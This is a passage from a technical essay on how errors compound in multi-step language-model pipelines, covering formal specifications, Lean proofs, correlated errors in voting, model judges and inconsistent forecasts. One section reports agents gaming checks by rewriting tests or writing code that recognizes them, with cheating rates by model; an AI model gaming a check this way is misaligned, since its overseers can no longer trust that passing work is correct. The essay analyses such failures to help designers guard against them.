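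The tests contain only valid inputs, so they can't reveal a missing precondition, but a verifier can because it checks any input that the contract allows. Missing preconditions account for most of the difference in soundness. Between 76% and 82% of the postcondition-only contracts admitted invalid inputs, which the prompt hadn't asked the model to exclude. When the researchers supplied the right preconditions themselves, the gap between the two prompts shrank to about 10 percentage points. They counted a contract as sound if the verifier found no violation within 60 seconds, so the true soundness rates may be lower.

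Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a postcondition that is always true never raises a false alarm. Richter and Wehrheim estimated completeness using faulty programs, typically about 55 per task. With ten attempts at each task, the models produced a sound contract that let the verifier catch every faulty program for only 58 to 69 of the 164 tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the results from VCG suggest the problem persisted a year later.

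An unsound contract in a pipeline tends to get noticed, because it flags correct outputs and somebody investigates. An incomplete contract is worse, because it lets wrong outputs through undetected. A missing precondition can also cause undetected errors if nobody then requires the previous step to establish it. In the loan pipeline, for example, the division step's contract would not state that interest must be above zero.

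Even an incomplete specification is often useful, because writing it forces people and models to state their assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a model formalize the company's agent toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They add that such a run finds bugs very well but does not yet establish whether the code is correct.

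### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Translation from ordinary language into formal statements has gone furthest in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. The proof checker will usually reject a proof if the model mistranslates one of its steps, but if the model mistranslates the theorem itself, the checker will be checking a proof of the wrong theorem.

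Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives four questions to ask about such a claim:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can largely handle the last three. Lean's reference manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called Comparator for them. Comparator checks a proof against a separately supplied statement and a list of permitted axioms, and can also run a second kernel. But somebody still has to supply the right statement.

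Xena gives the example of a wrong definition of Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the error soon comes to light. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one paper, on a question about commutative algebra open since 1960, the code proves a corollary. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

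A theorem that can be stated briefly in words may still need a long formal statement. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, and regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real group, since the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and unprovable. But if the definitions added a spurious group, the claim would only be weaker and the proof would still go through.

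*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal language, but warns that a poorly done effort would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Mathematicians at least have Mathlib, a shared Lean library with over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked, while a bank has no such library for the terms in its loan agreements.

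### When a wrong intermediate specification does no harm

Chlipala (2026), in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, argues that making a proved system longer can help, even if every component needs its own specification and many specifications are wrong. Hoare's rule for two steps in sequence shows why. The first step, $S_1$, leads from $P$ to an intermediate condition $M$, and the second, $S_2$, leads from $M$ to $Q$. The rule's conclusion mentions only $P$ and $Q$. If $M$ is too strong for $S_1$ to guarantee, the proof about $S_1$ fails, and if it is too weak to establish what $S_2$ needs, the proof about $S_2$ fails. If both proofs succeed, any remaining oddity in $M$ makes no difference to $Q$, so a skeptical auditor has to read $P$ and $Q$ but can skip $M$.

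In the first section's rounding example, the division step could meet its specification, but a proof that the next step then gives the right answer would fail at a ratio of 2.96. That failure would reveal the bad specification, so nobody would have to spot it by reading.

Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, has helped to build such systems, including an internet-connected lightbulb with one proof covering its application code, compiler and processor. The intermediate specifications in such a stack can be far longer than the top one, because the definition of a programming language may fill a book while the description of what a lightbulb should do fits on a page. With a single proof, only the top specification, the bottom one and the proof checker need to be trusted. CompCert's faulty description of the PowerPC processor was in the bottom layer, where this approach gives no protection.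 Developers can move the bottom specification to a lower level by verifying the hardware too. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies that announced work on verifying software, hardware or both in late 2026.

The argument requires all the proofs to be in one system, because otherwise the $M$ in one proof may differ from the $M$ in the other. Chlipala's example is a program that reads the 101st element of a list of 100. Its author may have proved it correct by assuming that such a read returns a safe default value, while the compiler's proof allows anything to happen. Both proofs are valid, but the compiler may still delete the program's safety checks.

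### Interfaces in ordinary language

In most reasoning pipelines $M$ is a phrase in English. Suppose the phrase in one component's prompt is "the company's operating profit", and the model reports 13 million, the figure before a restructuring charge of 2 million. The loan agreement defines operating profit as the figure after such charges. With interest of 4 million, the ratio is 3.25 using the model's figure and 2.75 using the agreement's definition. Each component satisfies the phrase under its own reading, but the answer "met" is wrong.

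This is Chlipala's mismatch again, but here no tool can find it. If the first component delivers $M_1$ and the second needs $M_2$, somebody has to establish that $M_1$ implies $M_2$. In a proof system that is an obligation like any other. In prose it is a reader's opinion, even if the reader is a model. The union bound can accommodate this with extra terms. Let $d_i$ be the probability that component $i$ produces an output that is right by its own reading and wrong by the next component's. Then

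$$\Pr[\text{the whole fails}] \le (e_1 + \dots + e_n) + (d_1 + \dots + d_{n-1}).$$

For 20 components, a mismatch rate of 0.5% at each of the 19 handovers adds 9.5 percentage points to the bound. Each additional intermediate specification can therefore weaken the guarantee.

A test of the whole pipeline can partly replace the missing proof. If the bank compares final answers with its lawyers' reading of the agreement, any ambiguity that changes those answers will show up as errors, and the rest are harmless. This is the same reasoning as Chlipala's, but the test covers only the sampled cases. A test of 600 borrowers has a better than even chance of missing an ambiguity that affects one borrower in a thousand.

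The loan pipeline is also hard to specify at the top and bottom of the stack. The top specification uses the term "operating profit", and the bottom one would have to define what the text of a set of accounts means. In a later essay, *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level*, Chlipala suggests widening the scope until a difficult concept becomes internal to the system. The essay treats human values as the worst kind of legacy system to put in a specification, because nobody designed them to be understood by a computer. A specification with $N$ separate concerns may also need a proof that covers $N^2$ interactions. An AI system might instead build its own models of people, and a proof could show that these models serve some simpler ultimate goal. Chlipala concedes that people may not be smart enough to write such a goal down.

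The bank's specification might be "lose less than 1% of the money lent each year", which does not mention operating profit. But proving that the pipeline meets it would require a formal model of how companies come to default and of much of the economy around them.

### Specifying safety in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building models of that kind. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes the effects an AI system's output would have, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that checks each output against the specification before the output takes effect. This design is meant to give guarantees about consequences, whereas the proved deciders described earlier guarantee properties of data.

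Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson also thinks the threats that matter most are too complicated to model. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Showing what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years, and even with the right equations, nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail. It is also unclear how to write a specification for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of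 context. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is equally doubtful about biology and says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for whatever actually happens. For example, a safety proof may need only a correct prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without the exact temperature. This also answers much of the objection about starting conditions, because the model can use a range where no measurement is available. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer backup system when they diverge. Martinez Suñé adds that the specification can include probabilities, so the proposal does not depend on a failure rate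 of zero.

The loan pipeline illustrates Ammann's point that soundness doesn't require precision. Suppose someone could show that the language model never overstates a company's profit by more than 5% and always reads the interest correctly. The bank could then answer "met" only if the reported profit is at least 3.15 times the interest. The true profit would then be at least $3.15/1.05 = 3$ times the interest, even though nobody knows it exactly. Some companies with a ratio only slightly above 3 would get no automatic answer. But a language model that reads the wrong column can be off by any amount. The only bound anyone can prove is that the figure occurs somewhere in the document, and nothing useful about the loan follows from that. So a sound model of the language model's behavior can be too vague to help, and it takes observation to show that a tighter one is still sound.

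The guarantee is conditional on the world model, and the monitor is there to detect when that model is wrong. One reader of Ammann's reply was therefore mistaken to think a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The same reader called the idea that useful sound models are feasible "risible", and this objection is harder to dismiss for anything that involves people. Another reader asked how one would write a specification that an AI system does not exploit human psychology, or a sound overapproximation of psychology itself.

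Narrower goals are more promising. A reader who defended the proposal against Dickson pointed to machines that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens. A program can check a DNA sequence against a list, and a designer can prove that the machine obeys the program. Dickson had criticized the broader goal of keeping the overall risk of harmful uses below a set bound. A list is not enough for that goal because it may omit a dangerous sequence. Some supporters have since moved towards narrower goals. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), a newsletter, dropped its former name, "Progress in GSAI", because its writer saw more value in relatively easy security work and no longer liked the word "guarantee".

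## Whether errors are independent and whether checks catch them

The composition rule requires small error rates, which can be measured once each component has a specification. The rule adds the rates, so it holds whether or not errors occur together, but the methods meant to keep the rates small do depend on this. Voting removes errors only if repeated attempts at a step go wrong in different ways, and a checker helps only if it rejects the mistakes the model actually makes. Software engineers tested the assumption behind voting forty years ago, using human programmers.

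### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams work separately to write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Butler and Finelli's three-version example used this method, which relies on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same fault from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results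 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, their expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

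Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Several programmers, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds its numbers. A shared mistake defeats a vote among the programs only on inputs where it shows up in more than one of them. The cosine mistake caused up to 206 failures in a single program but made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

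The specification probably didn't cause the shared errors, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, and that programmers tend to make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch one-off slips but miss shared misconceptions. If so, every check a designer adds before a vote makes the remaining errors more alike.

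Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming improves reliability less than the theory predicts and that people should hold off using it where lives depend on it. Even this annoyed some of the method's proponents, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misstating what the experiment had done.

### Why separate attempts fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Suppose the programmers never communicate, so that on any given input their failures really are independent. Two programs then both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

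$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The usual calculation includes only the first term. The second is zero if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. For example, if programs fail on 1% of inputs on average and all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead 2% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on one input in 200.

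For a language model, $x$ is a prompt and each sample is a new "program". Random sampling makes the attempts independent for a given prompt, but some prompts are still much harder than others.

Repeated attempts show how large this effect can be. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of customer-service tasks in one attempt, but only 25% in all eight of its attempts. If each attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would complete about 1.9% of the tasks all eight times. Evidently the model could do some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

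Correlated errors also limit how much retries help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model 50 multiplications of six-digit numbers in base 7. It got 14% right at the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 99% of the problems. The model solved 84%, so its chance of success on some problems must have been far below 14%. A smaller model solved no multiplication with seven or more digits, even in 32 attempts.

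### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tests coding agents on Knight and Leveson's specification. Across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, 48 of 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

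The excess is larger within a single language. Ron and colleagues and Shape of Code report slightly different counts, but both find more than 400 coincidences for each language, where independence predicts fewer than 60. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though they came from different companies and were written in different languages.

Most of these failures had one cause. The specification requires the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this error looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry, because the requirement is clear enough.

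They also tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. The average combines two quite different effects. A single bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, mostly alone, and outvoting it accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement. The remaining 131 failures are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs shared a flaw that affects 419 inputs. On those inputs, a program chosen at random would be wrong 37.5% of the time, and a vote among three would be wrong 31% of the time.

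*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same loss on a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded the programs that failed a few basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%.

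Asking for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests a program failed. Programs most often failed together on inputs at the edge of the permitted range, where a designer would most want an independent check. Groups of five from a single model reached 0.94, against 0.91 for mixed groups, presumably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that survived the first filter. A designer who can make only one improvement should probably choose a better model over a more varied set of models.

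### Different models, the same wrong answer

Two wrong votes do little harm if they are for different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four answers per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

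Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. But shared errors weaken the vote whatever their cause. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

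*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions, however different they are. Even with this correction, the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more. Stronger models therefore make fewer errors, but voting among them is less likely to correct the errors that remain. The models in both studies are now old, and the trend may not have continued.

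### What random seeds can do

*The Six Sigma Agent*, which has models vote on business tasks, bases its reliability calculation on the assumption that errors in separate calls with different random seeds are statistically independent. Under that assumption, if each call is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of 13 calls is wrong about once in a million. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the Six Sigma standard.

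The paper's own measurements contradict the assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports an error correlation of 0.42 between calls to the same model, 0.18 when the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) varies, and 0.08 between different families of models. It also gives a formula for correlated errors. With correlation $\rho$ and single-call error rate $p$,

$$\text{error after the vote} \le (1-\rho)\times(\text{error if independent}) + \rho\, p.$$

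With the best measured correlation, 0.08, and a 5% error rate, the second term of the paper's formula alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the stated result. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system tolerates a correlation of 0.99. Solving the formula correctly for a target of 3.4 errors per million with 13 calls gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005.

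The system collects more votes when the first five are divided, which happened in about 11% of actions. This doesn't help with a shared error, because five calls that make the same mistake look like a clear consensus. The paper concedes that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share. Designers also can't just assume independence where experiments can't establish it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

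MAKER's data are more useful because the researchers looked for shared errors. In their preliminary test of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong twice, but this is only weak evidence that errors are independent. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on an average of only 0.01 moves per 10,000. If shared errors had been fifty times as common as that, the test would still most likely have shown none.

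The full run, with about a million moves, was large enough to test whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes should both be wrong on one or two moves at most. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these responses lowered it, and this reduction mattered far more than the small improvement in the average error rate. A few moves remained much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. For tasks where this is a bigger problem, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky wording doesn't affect every vote.

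Errors can also be correlated across the steps of one task. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 runs in total, and found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer and harder. On software tasks, the average share of the work done correctly fell from 0.90 for jobs of up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. They attribute the faster-than-proportional decline partly to correlation between steps, since an agent that goes wrong at one step tends to keep going wrong.

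That explanation works for partly completed tasks, where one early error can spoil much of what follows, but it can't explain why fewer runs are free of errors. If the average error rate per step stays the same, bunching the errors together leaves more runs without any. A faster fall in complete successes therefore means that single steps go wrong more often in long or complex tasks, even before anything else has gone wrong. The composition rule allows for correlated errors but not for this higher error rate, because a designer who measured $e_i$ on short tasks would be adding up rates that are too low for long or complex ones.

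### When more votes make the answer worse

Suppose the model gives the right answer to some step with probability 0.4, and its wrong answers all agree. The voting formula gives the right answer a chance of

$$\frac{1}{1+(0.6/0.4)^k},$$

which is 40% for a single call, 23% for a margin of $k=3$ and 1.7% for $k=10$. A pipeline with one such step can't succeed more often than this, however good the others are.

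A low average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose the bank's model reads an account correctly 99 times in 100 for 99% of accounts, but only 4 times in 10 for the other 1%. A test on a random sample would show an error rate of 1.59%. A designer who assumes that this rate applies to every company would calculate the figures in the middle column below.

| Margin $k$ | Wrong readings if all accounts were alike | Wrong readings in fact |
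|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.59% | 1.59% |
| 3 | 0.0004% | 0.77% |
| 10 | practically none | 0.98% |

Voting with $k=3$ is worthwhile because it halves the errors, but it still leaves about 1,800 times as many as the designer expects. Adding more votes does harm, because they have nothing left to correct in the ordinary accounts and they make the wrong figure more likely to win in the difficult ones.

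The bank can detect this with fairly little computation by sampling the model ten times on each account in its test set and recording how often it gets each account wrong. Unlike a single pass, ten passes can show whether the model always fails on 2% of accounts or has a 2% chance of failing on every account, provided that employees have established the right answers.

### Retrying until a check passes

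A checker tests each answer instead of relying on agreement between answers. The simplest way to use one, and a common one, is to keep sampling until an answer passes, then go on to the next step. But even many retries may not make the result as reliable as one wants.

Liu and colleagues prove otherwise. Suppose 20% of the model's candidates for a step are wrong, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

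- right and accepted: $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$
- wrong and accepted: $0.2 \times 0.05 = 1\%$
- rejected: 27%

Each try has the same probabilities, regardless of earlier rejections. The odds that a passing candidate is right are therefore 72 to 1, whether it passes on the first try or the fiftieth. The accepted-error rate is $a = 0.01/0.73$, or about 1.4%.

Retries reduce only the risk that no candidate passes at all. If the checker rejects a candidate with probability $q$ and the system allows $R$ tries per step, the probability that all $N$ steps finish correctly is at least

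$$\big[(1-q^R)(1-a)\big]^N.$$

For 100 steps with the checker above, and with the same probabilities at every step, it comes to:

| Tries allowed per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 25% |

Going from 3 tries to 10 makes a big difference, and it's cheap, because a step needs only 1.4 tries on average. Beyond that, the accepted-error rate sets the limit. To keep the chance of failure below $d$ in the worst case, however many tries the system allows, the designer needs

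$$a < 1-(1-d)^{1/N}.$$

For $d = 5\%$, $a$ must be below about 0.0005 for 100 steps and about 0.00000005 for a million. These values are almost the same as $d/N$, the limit the union bound would require. The proof requires $a$ and $q$ to stay within their limits at each step, given that all earlier steps were correct, so like the union bound it doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

The checker in the example lets through nearly 27 times too many errors for 100 steps. It would have to pass at most 0.18% of wrong candidates instead of 5%. Alternatively, the bank could keep the checker and find a model that is wrong less than 1% of the time. Either improvement would be enough, but adding more retries can't replace them.

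A second checker may help, but how much depends again on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same pass rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of wrong candidates pass both, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 25% to 93%. If instead half of the wrong candidates that pass the first checker also pass the second, the chance rises only to 46%. If the second checker is the same model with the same prompt, it may add almost nothing. Liu and colleagues analyze repeated checks under the favorable assumption that the checkers' verdicts are independent once one knows whether the candidate is right.

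The threshold applies to the worst case, where no later step repairs an error. A system that can notice and undo earlier mistakes may do better. The theorem also assumes that a rejection does not influence the next try. Systems such as LLM4PR show the model why its answer failed. This feedback can improve the next candidate, but it can also make the candidate more likely to pass the check without making it more correct.

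Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the theorem directly. Their main task consists of pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, so a wrong answer to one doesn't necessarily make the other wrong, and the system continues even if no first answer qualifies. To apply the theorem, a designer has to measure $a$ on their own pipeline by having people examine outputs the checker accepted. Supporting a value of 0.0005 takes about 6,000 accepted outputs without an error.

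### Language models as checkers

An ordinary program that checks a division or a sorted list can make $a$ practically zero, and a proof checker does the same for proofs. When the task is reading accounts or judging an argument, the checker is usually another language model.

The best-known test of this ability is ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024). It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and a model has to find the first wrong step or state that there is none. The score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. GPT-4o scored about 62 and the reasoning model o1-mini about 88. Current models are much stronger at mathematics, but models that judge mathematics well do not judge every subject well. In Wang's test on reasoning about maps, model judges did far worse than a small program with fixed rules.

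Even an excellent judge may not be good enough for a long chain. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, and the judge passes 1% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones, the chance that all steps in a 100-step chain are correct is 76%.

A judge's benchmark score is also a poor guide to how it will treat a particular model's errors. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, most of all those from its own company. This happens because a judge that compares an answer with its own accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates more accurate models.

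To see what this can do to a pipeline, suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that they then agree 60% of the time, as on the first of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards. The judge passes 30% of the wrong answers. If the first model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge passes 90% of right answers, the accepted-error rate is 7.7%, and 100 correct steps in a row are about a 1-in-3,000 chance. (Agreement should be lower when the answer can be any number and not one of four options.)

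Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models judged free-text answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Meta model was more accurate, at 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A designer who relied on the Qwen judge to choose between the two models would have picked the less accurate one and overestimated its accuracy.

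Picking a judge from another company is therefore not enough. The bank would need to know what share of its own model's wrong readings the judge accepts, and it can only find that out by testing the judge on a set of those readings.

### Agents that exploit the check

All these calculations assume that wrong candidates are honest mistakes. A checker that passes 5% of honest mistakes may pass nearly all answers that a model has designed to get past it. For instance, an agent asked to make a program's tests pass may rewrite the tests or write code that recognizes them and returns the expected results.

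In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests, including how often agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These are not accepted-error rates, since a good checker may catch many attempts. They also come from one company's scenarios, and an ordinary pipeline step may offer less opportunity or reason to cheat. But the range is so wide that a designer can't assume that an estimate of $a$ for one model holds for the next, even if the two are equally accurate when they try. Even the best result in the table, 0.8%, is about 16 times the accepted-error rate that a 100-step task allows.

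Cheating also breaks the assumption that retries leave $a$ unchanged. An agent that sees each rejection can learn where the check is weak, so its tenth candidate may be more likely than its first both to pass and to be wrong. A designer can reduce this risk by hiding the details of the check from the agent, running the check where the agent can't modify it, and limiting the number of tries. But hiding the details also makes it harder for honest models to correct their work, because they use error messages to do so.

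Shared mistakes and cheating are both less of a concern when a check can use information the model never handled. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers, rather than leaving diversity to chance, work out how several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. In the loan pipeline, an obvious error to design against is a model reading the wrong column and reporting last year's profit as this year's. All ten votes may contain this error, and a second model may well confirm it. But the bank already has last year's figure on file from the previous review, so an ordinary program can compare the two numbers and send the accounts to an employee if they match. This check catches that one mistake every time, as long as the figure on file is right and the company hasn't restated it. It will almost never stop a correct reading, since few companies earn exactly the same profit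 two years running.

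## Whether correct parts make a correct whole

In the first section's rounding example, every component met its specification, but the answer was still wrong because the components' specifications together did not imply the specification of the whole. The designer of a reasoning pipeline usually divides the task in a way that looks sensible, without proving anything about how the parts fit together.

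### Two forecasts for one contract

Suppose the bank has lent money to two companies that are bidding for the same contract. One of them will win it, and only the winner will be able to repay its loan. One component reads the first company's file and gives that company a 60% chance of winning. Another reads the second company's file and gives that company 60% too. Both forecasts may be reasonable given what each component read, and each component may even be well calibrated, so that companies it gives a 60% chance win 60% of the time. But a program that adds up the expected repayments gets 1.2 loans, although exactly one will be repaid.

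Each component's specification allows any probability between 0 and 1, so together they allow every pair $(p_1, p_2)$ in the unit square. Only pairs on the line $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ are consistent, and neither component can check this because each has access to only one of the two numbers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves more generally that when a different component answers each part of a problem, consistency within the components guarantees consistency overall only if no constraint links one component's answers to another's.

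Kotawala also measured how often this goes wrong on groups of logically linked forecasting questions. Four fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, answered every question, and a program adjusted each model's answers to make them consistent with each other. For each question, the program then kept the answer of one randomly chosen model, roughly as a system does when it sends questions to different specialists. Across 1,876 such combinations, the assembled answers broke the rules of probability in 94% of the groups where exactly one of several outcomes must happen. The share was 66% for pairs of a statement and its negation, 43% for groups linked by "or" and 33% for groups linked by "and".

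Many of these violations were small. Kotawala measures the distance from the assembled answers to the nearest consistent set. That distance averaged 0.118 for the groups in which exactly one outcome occurs. The bank's two forecasts are 0.14 away from the nearest consistent pair, (0.5, 0.5). In a much worse case, four specialists each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 250%.

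With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (its reasoning switched off), the average distance fell to 0.072, but 97.8% of the groups were still inconsistent. Differences between models explain only part of the inconsistency, because four separate runs of a single model still showed 22% to 60% of it. Having a planning model choose the specialists and write their instructions halved the average distance on 20 groups, but all 20 remained inconsistent.

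### Three remedies that fell short, and two that worked

Kotawala tried three remedies that a designer might think of first, then a purely mathematical one.

| Remedy | Average distance | Groups still off by more than 0.05 | Groups made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% | |
| Give each specialist web search results | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Tell each specialist about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
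| Have another model combine the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Move to the nearest consistent answers | practically 0 | 0% | 0% |

The search and prompting tests used only 30 groups, which had an average distance of 0.260 before the search results. Kotawala counts all three remedies as failures. None of them guarantees consistency, but the combining model removed 87% of the inconsistency and would be useful to a designer who only wanted fewer contradictions.

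The mathematical remedy is simple when exactly one outcome must happen. If the probabilities add up to too much, a program subtracts an equal share of the excess from each, with an extra rule to stop any of them from going below zero. The bank's forecasts both become 50%. If the true chances are consistent, this can only bring the forecasts closer to them. For example, if the true chances are 70% and 30%, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But 50% is still a poor forecast for both companies, and someone who read both files together might have seen that the first was the favorite. The program can't recover the information that was lost when two components each read half of the evidence.

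Kotawala found that it also worked to let a planning model with strong reasoning abilities question the specialists through tools and then submit the final probabilities. This left no inconsistency in 200 trials, but used nearly seven calls per question instead of one. So capable models can combine the parts consistently if one model sees all of them.

The harm from inconsistent probabilities depends on how they are used. Repairing them before betting raised the typical payoff by about 18% for a bettor who divided a stake in proportion to the quoted probabilities, but by only 0.6% under betting rules that already corrected the inconsistency.

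The mathematical repair also requires someone to state the constraint. A program can't use the fact that exactly one bidder will win unless the designer writes it down. In a pipeline whose components exchange ordinary prose, most such constraints are unwritten, and Kotawala leaves open how to recover them.

### How finely to divide a tax decision

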